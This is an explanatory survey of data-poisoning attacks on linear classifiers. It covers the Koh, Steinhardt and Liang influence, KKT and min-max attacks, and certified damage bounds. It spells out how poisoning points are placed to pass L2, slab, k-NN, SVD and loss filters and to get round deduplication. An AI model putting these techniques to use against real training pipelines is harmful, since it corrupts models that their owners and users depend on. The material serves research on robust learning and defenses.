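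Flipped points pay for this with a weaker pull, because their length cannot exceed that of real data. Random flips have a further weakness, which is easy to calculate for least squares. Suppose the attacker adds flipped copies of a random share ε of the training points. On average, the sum of the products yx shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε, while the matrix of squares and cross-products grows by a factor of 1 + ε. The fitted parameters become

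$$\theta'\approx\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\theta.$$

With ε = 20%, θ shrinks to two thirds of its length but keeps its direction, so the sign of θ·x stays the same for every input. Random flips therefore change few predictions in a large data set. In a small one, the flipped points can differ from the average by chance and change the direction of θ.

Paudice and colleagues compared random label flips with the gradient attack on spam data, at a poisoning fraction of 20%. The filter they used measures each point's distance to the nearest of 20 sampled trusted points.

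| Attack on the spam classifier | Error without a filter | Error with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| gradient attack | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The gradient attack does more damage than the random flips to an unprotected classifier, but less once the defender filters the data. The training set had only 200 emails, so chance probably accounts for much of the damage from the flips, and the effect should be smaller with more data.

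An attacker can also choose which labels to flip. Paudice and colleagues flipped the labels of the examples that a clean model would fit worst once mislabeled. Filtering reduced the damage on digits but had only a limited effect on spam. They also tested a training method designed for randomly mislabeled data. It partly corrected for random flips on digits, but on spam its average error was higher than the unprotected classifier's.

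Koh and colleagues flipped the labels of test examples, added the relabeled examples to the training data, and found this attack significantly less effective than their own. They conclude that when a filter is in place, an attacker seems to need control over the features to do much damage with few points. This is compatible with the findings of Paudice and colleagues, who compared flips with an attack that ignores the filter, at poisoning fractions of up to 20%. Koh and colleagues compared flips with attacks that account for the filter, and allowed at most 3%.

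### What the filters assume

Outlier detection works best when anomalies arise independently, as recording errors usually do. Such errors are unlikely to land in the same unusual place, so isolation is a good sign that something is wrong. An attacker, however, can place points together. If six copies of a poisoning point sit at one location, each has five neighbors at distance zero, and a k-NN filter with k = 5 gives all six the lowest possible score, however far they are from the clean data. Koh and colleagues design their attacks to exploit this weakness. Detectors that compare points only with trusted data, like those of Paudice and colleagues, do not have it.

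The filters also depend on the attacker having little influence over the detector. If the defender computes centroids from the full training set, the poisoning points shift those centroids. In a class with 500 clean points, 30 poisoning points at distance R from the centroid move it by 30/530 of that distance, or about 6%, which barely changes the L2 scores. With 300 poisoning points, the centroid moves by 37.5% of R, and many clean points may then look as anomalous as the poisoning points.

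The low error rates that Steinhardt and colleagues found with 30% poisoning points depended on filters that knew the true centroids. Their attack raised the error on the digits 1 and 7 to 40% when the defender computed the centroids from the poisoned data instead. According to Koh and colleagues, the attack moved the centroids until the slab filter no longer worked. At poisoning fractions of 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error on these digits.

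Some filters do not depend on the training data. Steinhardt and colleagues mention one that accepts only documents made up of approved words. An attacker cannot shift such a rule by adding data, but someone has to write it in advance, and it may exclude legitimate documents. A trusted data set is more flexible, but Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who gets points into it can poison the detector too. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attack without also rejecting clean points that are unlike it.

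## Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018): projecting poisoning points into the accepted region

An attacker who expects a filter can still follow the gradient, as long as every poisoning point ends up in the region the filter accepts. Koh and colleagues used this idea in an indiscriminate attack called the influence attack. It moves the points along the influence gradient of Koh and Liang, then projects them back into the region that the L2 and slab filters accept after each step. In their experiments, the defender trains a linear SVM.

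### The attack as a loop

For a poisoning point with label y, the two filters and the rules for valid inputs define the feasible set

$$F_y=\{x \text{ valid}:\; \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le r_y \;\text{ and }\; \lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert\le s_y\}.$$

The filters drop any point with a score above the cutoff r_y or s_y. Ignoring the rules for valid inputs, the accepted region is a ball around the class centroid with caps cut off on two opposite sides, because the slab filter accepts only points between two parallel planes.

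The attacker repeats five steps:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data and the current poisoning points, which gives θ̂.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average test loss and solve Hs = g for s, where H is the Hessian of the training loss.
3. Move each poisoning point from x to x − ηMᵀs, where M = ∇ₓ∇_θℓ is the mixed derivative of that point's loss and η is the step size.
4. Replace each moved point with the nearest point in F_y.
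5. Refit the filters to the clean data and the new poisoning points.

The second step takes the most computation, but the attacker can use the same solution s for all the poisoning points. The attacker must also retrain the model in every round. The same paper describes two other attacks that avoid differentiating through training, one based on the KKT conditions and the other on a min-max problem.

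The attacker needs to refit the filters after adding poisoning points because those points change the region the filters accept. Suppose a class has 2,000 clean points and the filter drops the farthest 5%, which is 100 points. If the attacker adds 62 points to this class, the filter drops 103. The cutoff distance therefore falls slightly, and poisoning points placed exactly on the old edge may now lie outside. The poisoning points also pull the centroid toward themselves, which helps the attacker.

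### Why the nearest accepted point is unique

A ball is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The space between two parallel planes is also convex, and so is the intersection of the two regions.

Convexity guarantees that step 4 has only one answer. Suppose two different accepted points p and q were both nearest to x, at distance d. Their midpoint m would lie in the set as well, and its distance from x would satisfy

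$$\lVert x-m\rVert^2=d^2-\tfrac14\lVert p-q\rVert^2.$$

This is less than d², so m would be nearer than either of them, which contradicts the assumption.

The attacker has to project onto the region that both filters accept, since projecting for one filter and then the other can give a different point. In an invented two-dimensional example, the class centroid is at the origin and the first axis runs along the line between the two centroids. The L2 filter accepts points up to 5 units from the origin, and the slab filter accepts first coordinates between −3 and 3. A gradient step moves a poisoning point to (12, 5). Moving it to the edge of the slab gives (3, 5), which is still too far from the origin, and shrinking that point to length 5 gives about (2.6, 4.3). Both filters accept this result, but the nearest accepted point is the corner (3, 4), which is also more useful to an attacker who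 wants to go as far as possible along the first axis.

The k-NN filter offers no such guarantee. If the clean points form two tight clumps ten units apart, and the filter accepts only points within one unit of a clump, then a point halfway between them is equally close to two accepted regions. The loss and SVD filters accept convex sets as long as the model and the directions V stay fixed. For a linear SVM, for example, a limit on the hinge loss admits every point on one side of a plane. But moving the poisoning points can change the model and the directions a great deal, whereas a few percent of poisoning points hardly move the centroids. The L2 and slab filters are therefore the easiest to build into the projection, and the attack has to get past the other three in a different way.

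### How earlier attacks limited their points

The earlier attacks all limited where their poisoning points could go, but the limits had different origins. Summaries of this research sometimes wrongly describe these attacks as unconstrained.

| Attack | Where the points may go | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012 | a box of feature values | a range chosen in advance |
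| Mei and Zhu, 2015 | a permitted attack space 𝔻 | what the attacker is able to change |
| Koh and Liang, 2017 | images with the same 8-bit values as the original | what a person or a file format would not register |
| Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018 | the feasible set of the L2 and slab filters | the defender's own rule for discarding data |

Koh and colleagues write that the attacks of 2012 and 2015 lacked a projection step, and they credit the idea to two 2017 papers, one by Koh and Liang and one by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang. This is slightly unfair to Mei and Zhu, whose general method does project back onto 𝔻, although the projection changed nothing in their wine and spam experiments. The attack of Steinhardt and colleagues had also looked for points that a filter would accept, so using the filter's region was not entirely new. The 2018 attack combines the two ideas by following the gradient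 through the trained model and projecting the poisoning points onto the set that a filter accepts. It refits the filter as the points move.

The choice of region matters because a box does little to limit how far a point can be from the rest of the data. In an image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, opposite corners of the box are √784 = 28 units apart, so a point can have every pixel in range and still be an extreme outlier. The 8-bit limit is far stricter, but an image within it can still move far in the features that the top layer uses.

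A ball fits the data better than a box does, but in high dimensions it still includes extreme points. Suppose a class has 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared deviations add up, so a typical clean point lies about 28 units from the centroid, and the L2 filter has to accept points at that distance. Clean points reach that distance through many small deviations, but a poisoning point can lie 28 standard deviations out in a single direction and still pass. The slab filter limits such deviations only along the line between the two centroids. Real features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the attacker's advantage is usually smaller than in this example, but it is one reason a filter can pass points that no clean source would produce.

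### Why projection alone is not enough

The projection by itself adds little to the older attack. On the Enron spam data, the basic attack with the projection never raised the error above 10%.

One reason is that the projection ignores the other filters. A point on the edge of the ball may pass the L2 filter but still be far from all other points, lie outside the main directions of the data and have a high loss. A defender could then catch it by using the k-NN, SVD or loss filter instead.

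The gradient is another weak point. With a plain hinge loss, the influence formula ignores the response of the margin support vectors, and the gradient vanishes once a poisoning point becomes a reserve point. The smooth curve that Koh and Liang used for the hinge loss helps with both problems. With that curve, a point's pull is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((y\,f(x)-1)/\tau\big)}$$

times the pull of a fully misfitted point. Just outside the margin, at y f(x) = 1.2, this is about 0.12 if τ = 0.1, so the gradient can still move the point back to where it does damage. If τ = 0.01, the pull is about two billionths and the attacker is stuck again. A larger τ keeps more points in play but describes a model further from the SVM that the defender will train.

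Koh and colleagues also changed the attack to put all the poisoning points at two locations and to use a different constraint for data made up of word counts.

### Two locations are enough

The projection doesn't keep poisoning points close to one another. If two points with the same label both have positive loss under the plain hinge loss, then M = −yI for both, and the attacker moves them by the same step, ηys. The distance between them therefore stays the same until one reaches the margin or the edge of the feasible set. The shared step also suggests that moving such points as a single group would make the attack only slightly less effective.

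Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoning points, one for each label, when the defender trains a two-class SVM and discards every point outside accepted regions fixed in advance. The region for each label must be convex. If some set of poisoning points in these regions makes training produce the parameters θ̂, then copies of two such points, no more numerous in total than the original set, also produce θ̂. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point.

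The proof uses the fact that, when the weight on the hinge loss is fixed, the trained parameters of an SVM without a bias are a fixed multiple of the sum of the misfitted points' hinge-loss gradients. The objective has only one minimum, so any poisoning points with the same total gradient at θ̂ make training end at θ̂.

Points outside the margin on the correct side exert no pull on the model's parameters, so the attacker can drop them. If k misfitted points with the label +1 remain, their total pull is k times their mean. The mean lies in the accepted region because that region is convex. It is also misfitted, because its value of y f(x) is the average of k values below 1. The attacker can therefore replace the k points with k copies of their mean without changing the total pull. The same argument works for the label −1. A point exactly on the edge of the margin pulls with partial strength,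 so the attacker uses a weighted mean and may need a fractional number of copies.

As an invented example, suppose θ̂ = (1, 0) and the attacker has three points labeled +1, at (−2, 3), (−4, −1) and (2, 5). The point (2, 5) has f(x) = 2 and lies outside the margin, so it has no effect. The other two contribute a total of (−6, 2) to the negative gradient, and two copies of (−3, 1) can replace them because they contribute the same total. The total hinge loss is also unchanged at 8, but the individual losses change from 3 and 5 to 4 for each copy.

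The argument extends to any loss c(v), with v = −y f(x), that is convex and increasing and whose ratio c″/c′ never increases with v. The logistic loss meets these conditions. In logistic regression, a point pulls with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives its label. If two points of the same class have strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, their mean, weighted by strength, has a strength of about 0.80, so 1.74 copies of it supply the combined strength of 1.4. The condition on the ratio ensures that the replacement never needs more copies than the number of points it replaces.

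The theorem guarantees that two good locations exist, but not that a gradient search will find them. It also assumes a fixed feasible set, whereas the defender's filters depend on the poisoning points. The L2 filter is unlikely to reject the mean that replaces several points, since the mean is never farther from a given centroid than the farthest of those points. But the replacement can still change the centroids and the cutoffs.

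### How copies get past the other three filters

Six identical copies of a poisoning point are enough to pass the k-NN filter, and an attacker who adds 3% to the Enron training set of 4,137 emails has about 124 points to divide between two locations.

Copies also help poisoning points pass the loss filter, because fitting many identical points reduces the training loss more than fitting one, as in the example with twenty clean points. To pass, the poisoning points only have to stay out of the worst-fitting 5% of their class.

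The SVD filter flags points that lie outside the directions holding most of the data's squared length, but enough copies of a poisoning point can make its direction one of these. Suppose there are 4,000 clean points, each with a squared length of 100, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Each direction then holds a total squared length of 400. If the attacker adds 120 points of the same length, split equally between two new directions, each new direction holds 6,000, or 15 times as much. The filter would count both among the main directions and give the poisoning points scores near zero. If each of the 120 points had its own direction, that direction would hold only 100, and the filter could treat many of the points as anomalies.

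The attacker can therefore pass these filters without including them in the projection. Concentrating the points also reduces the work in each round, which now involves two locations instead of 124 separate points.

### Word counts and random rounding

The features of an Enron email are word counts, which must be whole numbers. Whole numbers do not form a convex set, so the projection is no longer guaranteed to be unique. For example, 0.5 is equally close to 0 and 1. The mean of two valid emails may also be invalid, so the theorem about two locations no longer applies exactly.

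Koh and colleagues let the counts take fractional values during the search, then round them at random. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with 30% probability and 2 otherwise, so its expected value doesn't change. A misfitted point's expected contribution to an SVM's gradient doesn't change either, because that contribution is proportional to the point itself.

Rounding increases an email's expected squared length by p(1 − p) for each word count with fractional part p. For example, an email with 1,000 word counts of 0.01 has a squared length of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. After rounding, it contains about ten words that each occur once, and its expected squared length is 10. Its length grows tenfold, from about 0.3 to about 3.2.

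This would skew a search that measured length before rounding. If the attacker wants to increase all 1,000 counts equally, the fractional email extends as far in that direction as a real email of ten words, but has one hundredth of the squared length. The search would favor such emails, but the L2 filter might reject them once their counts were rounded to whole numbers.

The remedy is to apply the L2 limit to the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count x between the whole numbers k and k + 1, the expected square is

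$$k^2+(2k+1)(x-k).$$

This is the straight line that joins the squares of the two neighboring whole numbers.

| Count before rounding | Its square | Expected square after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

The corrected limit removes the false advantage of small fractions. The feasible set remains convex because the slope of the joined lines never decreases, so every point still has a unique projection.

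However, the limit holds only on average. In the example with 1,000 counts of 0.01, the number of words after rounding has a standard deviation of about 3, so some rounded emails would be noticeably longer than expected. Rounding can also undo the concentration, because two copies of this email rounded separately would usually share no words and lie about 4.4 units apart. Rounding once and copying the result keeps the copies identical, but any rounding error then affects all of them.

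### Results on spam, photographs and digits

In the experiments, the filters dropped 5% of the points in each class, and the attacker could add up to 3%. The table gives the test errors from the paper's main text.

| Data set | Error without poisoning | Error under the influence attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam, ε = 1% | 3% | 13% |
| Enron spam, ε = 3% | 3% | 21% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | about 1% | almost unchanged |

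Dogfish is the set of dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang used, with each image represented by 2,048 network features. MNIST-1-7 contains the handwritten digits 1 and 7.

The paper reports the Enron error at 3% poisoning inconsistently, as 21% in the text and 23% in a caption. With the filter held fixed instead of refitted, the error was 18.3%. Refitting therefore seems to help the attack, but the gain is comparable to the gap between the two reported figures. All three errors are far higher than the basic version of the attack produced.

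The first poisoning points raise the error most. On Enron, the first 1%, about 41 emails, adds ten percentage points to the error, and another 2% adds about eight. A defender who keeps the poisoning fraction low by limiting how much data any one source can supply would therefore still lose a serious amount of accuracy.

The results differ sharply between data sets. MNIST-1-7 has about 13,000 training images with 784 pixels each, or nearly 17 images per feature. Dogfish and Enron have only about 0.9 and 0.8 examples per feature. This fits Koh and Liang's observation that their attack worked along directions in which the training images barely vary. But three data sets are too few to establish the pattern, and the number of examples per feature cannot explain why the attack did so much more damage on Enron than on Dogfish.

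The digit result agrees with the guarantee that Steinhardt and colleagues gave for these digits. In Biggio and colleagues' experiment, which used 100 training images, a single image could do serious damage. With 13,000 training images and a filter, even hundreds of optimized points barely changed the model.

### Which filters mattered

The L2 filter was essential to the defense, while the k-NN and SVD filters contributed little. This is expected from the geometry, because the L2 filter limits how far a poisoning point can lie from the centroid in any direction, and therefore how much it can influence the model. Duplicating a point does not evade this limit, because twenty identical points are as far from the centroid as one, apart from the small shift they cause in the centroid.

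The slab filter cannot replace the L2 filter, because a poisoning point can move any distance perpendicular to the line between the centroids without raising its slab score.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a later paper on robust training, attributes the failure of such defenses to their assumption that poisoning points lie far from clean ones. That explanation fits attacks that hide poisoning points among clean data, such as the feature-matching attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The influence attack's points can instead remain far from every clean point, at the edge of the ball, as long as enough other poisoning points are there too.

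### What the attack takes for granted

The attack assumes full knowledge, but an approximate test set would probably be adequate, because the gradient averages over many test points. The clean training data are harder to replace, since they determine the trained model, the Hessian, the centroids and the cutoffs. The attack is especially sensitive to errors in the feasible set. It pushes its points toward the edge of the accepted region, so a small error in an estimated cutoff could cause the filter to drop all the copies at one location. An attacker with surrogate data could leave a safety margin, but the points would then have a weaker pull on the model.

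The attacker does not need to know which of the five filters the defender will use, which makes the results more worrying for defenders. The same poisoning points have to do damage under every filter, so the defender in effect chooses a filter after seeing the attack.

Koh and colleagues consider only automated defenses and assume that no person examines the training points. For spam, inspection could be very effective. The attacker optimizes word counts, and any email with those counts may read as nonsense, which a reviewer would see repeated dozens of times. In the Dogfish experiment, the poisoning points are lists of network features, and the attacker would still have to find images that produce them. The attack shows how the classifier and the filters would respond to such points, but not whether someone could supply them.

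The defender also keeps duplicates. Deleting exact duplicates would reduce 124 poisoning emails to two, which would have little effect among 4,137 emails. This precaution is easy to take, but the attacker can get around it by adding a different harmless word to each copy. Any two copies then have one word each that the other lacks, which puts them only √2 ≈ 1.4 units apart. If ordinary emails differ by many words, a k-NN filter would still count the copies as close neighbors. A defender could remove near-duplicates too, but real spam campaigns also send many slightly different versions of one message, and a spam filter needs to learn from those.

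## Faster attacks, and a bound on what any attack can do

The influence attack is slow, and it can still stop at a poor local maximum. On the Enron spam data, it took 286 minutes to reach a test error of 17%. Koh and colleagues could not run it on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, because it was too slow. Their KKT and min-max attacks avoid differentiating through training, and the argument behind the min-max attack also gives an upper limit on the damage any attacker could do.

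### Choosing the parameters first

The attacker's problem becomes much easier if the attacker first chooses the parameters they want the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call these decoy parameters. They should have high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well.

Training ends at the decoy parameters θ_d if they meet the KKT condition, which for unconstrained parameters means that the training gradient is zero. The clean data alone give a nonzero gradient at θ_d, because other parameters fit them better. The attacker knows θ_d and the clean data, so this gradient is a fixed vector, and the poisoning points only have to cancel it.

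In the example with twenty clean points, if the loss is half the squared error, the clean points have a total gradient of 20(θ − 1). Suppose the attacker wants the defender to learn θ_d = 0.25, where this gradient is −15. A poisoning point (x, −1) has a gradient of x(θ_d x + 1), which is 3 at x = 2, the edge of the accepted region. Five copies cancel the −15, and training on all 25 points gives θ = 0.25. The attacker finds the number of copies with one division, without computing the derivative of θ with respect to x.

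Some parameters are out of reach. The clean data fit θ_d = −1 very badly, so the clean gradient there is −40. The best accepted point with the label −1 contributes only 0.25, and the attacker would need 160 copies of it to hold the model there.

For an SVM, a misfitted point has the gradient −yx. Write g for the average hinge-loss gradient of the clean data at θ_d, and let the attacker place fractions ε₊ and ε₋ of poisoning points at x₊ and x₋, one location per label. The attacker then solves

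$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\;\big\lVert g+(1+\varepsilon)\lambda\theta_d-\varepsilon_+x_++\varepsilon_-x_-\big\rVert^2$$

over accepted points that θ_d does not fit with room to spare, meaning θ_d·x₊ ≤ 1 and θ_d·x₋ ≥ −1. (The paper omits the factor 1 + ε, which is close to 1.) With ε₊ and ε₋ fixed, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the 3% between the two labels and kept the one that gave the highest test error.

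Decoy parameters also help an attacker get past the loss filter, which the influence attack passes partly by luck. An attacker who knows roughly which parameters training will produce can require every poisoning point to have a low loss under them.

### Finding decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues find candidate parameters by flipping the labels of some test examples, adding several copies of them to the clean data and training a model on the mixture. The flipped examples are used only to produce these parameters, so they can far outnumber the poisoning points that the attacker eventually adds.

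A short argument explains why the resulting model should still fit the clean data. Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data, and let F be the number of flipped examples divided by the number of clean ones. The decoy model has the lowest total loss on the mixture, so its total cannot exceed that of θ_c. Since losses are never negative, it follows that

$$L(\theta_d;\text{clean})\le L(\theta_c;\text{clean})+F\cdot L(\theta_c;\text{flipped}).$$

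The last term is small if there are few flipped examples and θ_c fits them well. The paper is inconsistent about the second condition. In one place it selects examples whose original labels the clean model fits badly, which suits the argument, and in another it selects examples whose flipped labels the model fits badly, which does not. The number of flipped examples is not always small either. On Enron, Koh and colleagues used up to 33 copies of each selected example. If they selected half of the 1,035 test emails, there would be about four flipped examples for every clean one, and the inequality would guarantee very little.

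The attack doesn't rely on this argument, because the attacker can try many candidates. On Enron, different selections and numbers of copies gave 99 sets of decoy parameters. Koh and colleagues discarded any set that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. They also found that the poisoning points did not have to produce the decoy parameters exactly. Aiming for very damaging parameters and falling short sometimes did more harm than reaching moderately damaging ones.

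An attacker who already has a target model, as in Mei and Zhu's framework, can use it as the decoy parameters θ_d. The main weakness of the decoy search is that it ignores the filters, so it may return parameters that no points passing the filters can produce.

### From an attack to a bound

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted to know how much damage any attack could do, including attacks nobody had invented yet. They first replace the test loss with the clean training loss, which should be about the same for a large data set and a suitably regularized model. They then add the loss on the poisoning points. This can only increase the total, so an upper bound on the combined loss is also an upper bound on the clean loss.

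The attacker now wants to maximize the same quantity that the defender minimizes. Write L_c and L_p for the average losses on the clean and poisoning points, and 𝓕 for the set of points, with their labels, that the filter accepts. The worst combined loss is

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\;\min_\theta\big[L_c(\theta)+\varepsilon L_p(\theta)\big]\;\le\;\min_\theta\Big[L_c(\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

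On the left, the attacker chooses a set of points first and the defender responds with a model. On the right, the order is reversed, which can only help the attacker. Once the model is fixed, the most harmful choice is to put every poisoning point at the accepted location with the highest loss, so the expression in the large brackets on the right, U(θ), is easy to compute. Its value at any θ is an upper bound on M.

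Computing the bound also produces an attack. The algorithm finds the point that the current model fits worst among those the filters accept, adds it to the attack, and moves the model one gradient step to lower U. It repeats this εn times. For a linear SVM with the L2 and slab filters, finding the worst point means minimizing yθ·x over a convex region.

The attack's loss approaches the bound because of a result from online learning, the study of models that update after each example. The regret of such a model is the total loss it incurs along the way minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, which here is the model that the defender will train on the clean data and the collected points. The gap between the lowest U found and the combined loss that the attack achieves is therefore at most the regret divided by the number of steps. With a convex loss and a suitable update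 rule, this average regret shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows.

In the example with twenty clean points, the filter accepts |x| ≤ 2 and labels of ±1. The accepted point with the highest squared error has an error of (1 + 2|θ|)². With five poisoning points, ε is 0.25 and

$$U(\theta)=(1-\theta)^2+0.25\,(1+2|\theta|)^2,$$

which is lowest at θ = 0.25, where it equals 1.125. Five copies of (2, −1) also give θ = 0.25 and a combined loss of 1.125, so the attack meets the bound exactly. But only half of that, 0.5625, is loss on the clean points. The other half is the poisoning points' own loss, which does the attacker no good. No five accepted points can raise the clean loss above 0.5625, so even a bound that is exact for the combined loss is twice as high as the real maximum damage.

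### The conditions for the bound

The certificate covers an unlimited variety of attacks, but only if the training loss is close to the test loss and convex. Because of the first condition, it does not cover attacks that exploit overfitting. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so an attacker might trap training at a bad local minimum, which the certificate also does not cover.

Another assumption is that the defender trains on all the clean data, including points that the filter would discard. Steinhardt and colleagues consider this harmless if the filter is not too aggressive. Yet their example filters have cutoffs at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each discards 30% of the clean points. Koh and colleagues discard only 5%. A stricter filter lowers the bound because it gives the attacker less room, but it also makes it harder to believe that the discarded clean data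 do not matter.

The most restrictive condition is that the filter stays fixed whatever the attacker adds. Steinhardt and colleagues satisfy it with an oracle filter that knows the true class centroids, which no real defender does. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so they recommend it for comparing defenses during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. Guarantees that come from splitting the training data can be computed without the clean data.

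### Certified error on images and text

A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average hinge loss is also a bound on the error rate. With ε = 30% and the oracle filter, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, while their attacks reached at most 4%. Except when ε was small, the model fitted the poisoning points almost perfectly, so their loss contributed little to the bound, unlike in the small example.

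Steinhardt and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on the test loss against the same filter. It did significantly less damage than their own attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu had described their SVM attack problem as convex, but they later told Steinhardt and colleagues that it is not, so it can have local optima too.

The bound is much less informative for text. On Enron and IMDB it lies far above the damage the attack achieved, and the true worst case could be anywhere between the two. Part of the gap arises because word counts must be whole numbers, a constraint that the bound ignores and the attack has to satisfy by approximate methods. Even so, the attack raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%, against a filter that knew the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the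 region the filter accepts without moving the classes further apart.

When the defender computes the centroids from the poisoned data, the filter depends on the poison, which makes the bound harder to calculate. The worst attack may need four locations instead of one, because some points do damage by moving the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues find good locations by solving a small optimization problem for each of many randomly sampled ways of dividing the poison, which is less rigorous than the calculation for a fixed filter. For MNIST-1-7, they obtained a worst-case training loss of 0.12 at poisoning fractions up to 5%. At a poisoning fraction of 30%, their attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%, more than twice the limit they had certified with the oracle.

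### Adding decoy parameters to the min-max attack

The basic min-max attack is weak at small poisoning fractions for the same reason the bound is loose in the small example. It maximizes the combined loss, and the easiest way to do that may be to add points that the model never fits. Those points hardly change the clean loss, and the loss filter removes them.

Koh and colleagues solved this by accepting only points whose hinge loss under the decoy parameters is at most 0.25. At each step, the attack picks the point that the current model fits worst among those that the decoy model fits well. Training can reduce the loss on these points by moving the model toward the decoy parameters. Once the model gets there, the points have low loss, so the loss filter doesn't remove them. On Enron, this raised the error under the loss filter from 10.0% to more than 20%.

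The min-max attack also chooses the label of each poisoning point as it goes, so it extends easily to more than two classes. An attack on an SVM with k classes can require k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits, and trying every way of dividing the poison among 90 locations is infeasible. With ε = 3%, the min-max attack raised the error on all ten MNIST digits from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter. Its main limitation is that it works only as an indiscriminate attack, because it uses the training loss in place of the test loss.

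### Is the gradient through training necessary?

These results are for ε = 3%. Each error was measured with whichever of the five filters protected the model best. The attacker computed the accepted region once, from the clean data.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Time to reach 17% on Enron | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
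| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The differences in error are less impressive than the differences in time. Random rounding of the word counts adds some chance to every result, so the 1.2 points between KKT and min-max on Enron may mean little. Refitting the filter during the search would also bring the influence attack to 21% or more, though the other two might gain from refitting as well. The KKT attack, on the other hand, reached 17% more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, which had the help of a graphics processor. The min-max attack needed its 28 minutes to process a single set of decoy parameters, but that one set already gave an error of 23.0%. (Koh and colleagues measured these times against the L2 filter alone.)

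An attacker therefore doesn't need the derivative of the trained parameters when the target is a linear model. The method of Cinà and colleagues, which places mislabeled points where the attacked class is densest, doesn't need the target model either. It builds each point as a weighted sum of a few real examples, so the attacker optimizes one number per example instead of one for each of the 3,072 color values in a small photograph. It matched the gradient attacks on digits and on photographs of frogs, horses and ships, against both logistic regression and SVMs.

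These experiments used no outlier filter, and label flips did much less damage when Koh and colleagues tested them against filters. Differentiating through training therefore seems a computationally heavy way to find good points for a linear model, but an attacker who has few points and must pass a filter still needs some way to optimize where those points go.

The influence attack still has some advantages. It needs no decoy parameters, and it can target a few chosen inputs, which the min-max attack cannot do. The KKT attack can also target chosen inputs, but it is fast only because its optimization problem for an SVM is convex once θ_d is fixed. For other models, that problem may not be convex even if the training loss is.

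### When the defender trains a different model

Koh and colleagues computed poisoning points for one learner on Enron and tested them on another to see what happens when the attacker is wrong about the defender's training procedure.

The first test varied the strength of regularization. The attacker assumed λ = 0.09, the value chosen by validation on clean data, while the defender used values from 0.009 to 0.9. At λ = 0.009 with the L2 filter, the error fell below 10% under the influence attack but was still 22% under the min-max attack. In general, the influence attack transferred worst and the min-max attack best, plausibly because the influence attack adjusts its points to the exact response of one trained model, whereas the min-max attack collects points that were harmful to a series of models.

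In two further tests, the defender either stopped training after a single pass through the data or replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which now prevented much of the damage. Poisoning points whose loss is just low enough to pass the filter under the expected model can easily exceed its threshold under a slightly different one. The L2 filter doesn't have this sensitivity because it uses a point's distance from the centroid, which doesn't depend on the model.

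This makes the loss filter more useful in practice than the full-knowledge results suggest, but it is not a secure defense. An attacker can allow for uncertainty by choosing points with a lower loss under the decoy parameters, as Koh and colleagues recommend. The fixed limit of 0.25 in the min-max attack may already have had this effect. When the defender raised λ above 0.09, the min-max attack at first became more damaging under the loss filter, unlike the other two attacks.

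### Regularization can help the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that, for attacks against the L2 filter, test error generally rose as the defender regularized more, even though stronger regularization limits how far any one training point can move the parameters. The filter accepts the same points whatever the regularization strength λ is, so the change came from the training itself. They explain that a heavily regularized model is less able to fit the clean and the poisoning points at the same time.

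An invented example shows how this can happen without any outliers. Suppose the first feature separates the classes by a small margin, and the second varies widely but is unrelated to the class. Of 100 clean points, 25 lie at each of (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) with the label +1, and 25 at each of (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1) with the label −1. The attacker adds three points at (0, −1) labeled +1, which are no farther from the origin than the clean points. The defender trains an SVM without a bias term.

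| λ | θ on clean data | Clean error | θ with three poisoning points | Error on the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (10, 0) | 0% | (20, −1) | 0% |
| 0.05 | (2, 0) | 0% | (1.94, −0.58) | 50% |

With weak regularization, the model can fit the poisoning points by giving the second feature a weight of −1 and doubling the first weight to keep the clean points on the correct side. Strong regularization prevents such a large first weight. Every point then lies inside the margin and contributes its full yx, so θ is proportional to the sum of yx over all points. The clean points contribute (10, 0) and the three poisoning points contribute (0, −3), which is enough to misclassify half of the clean points.

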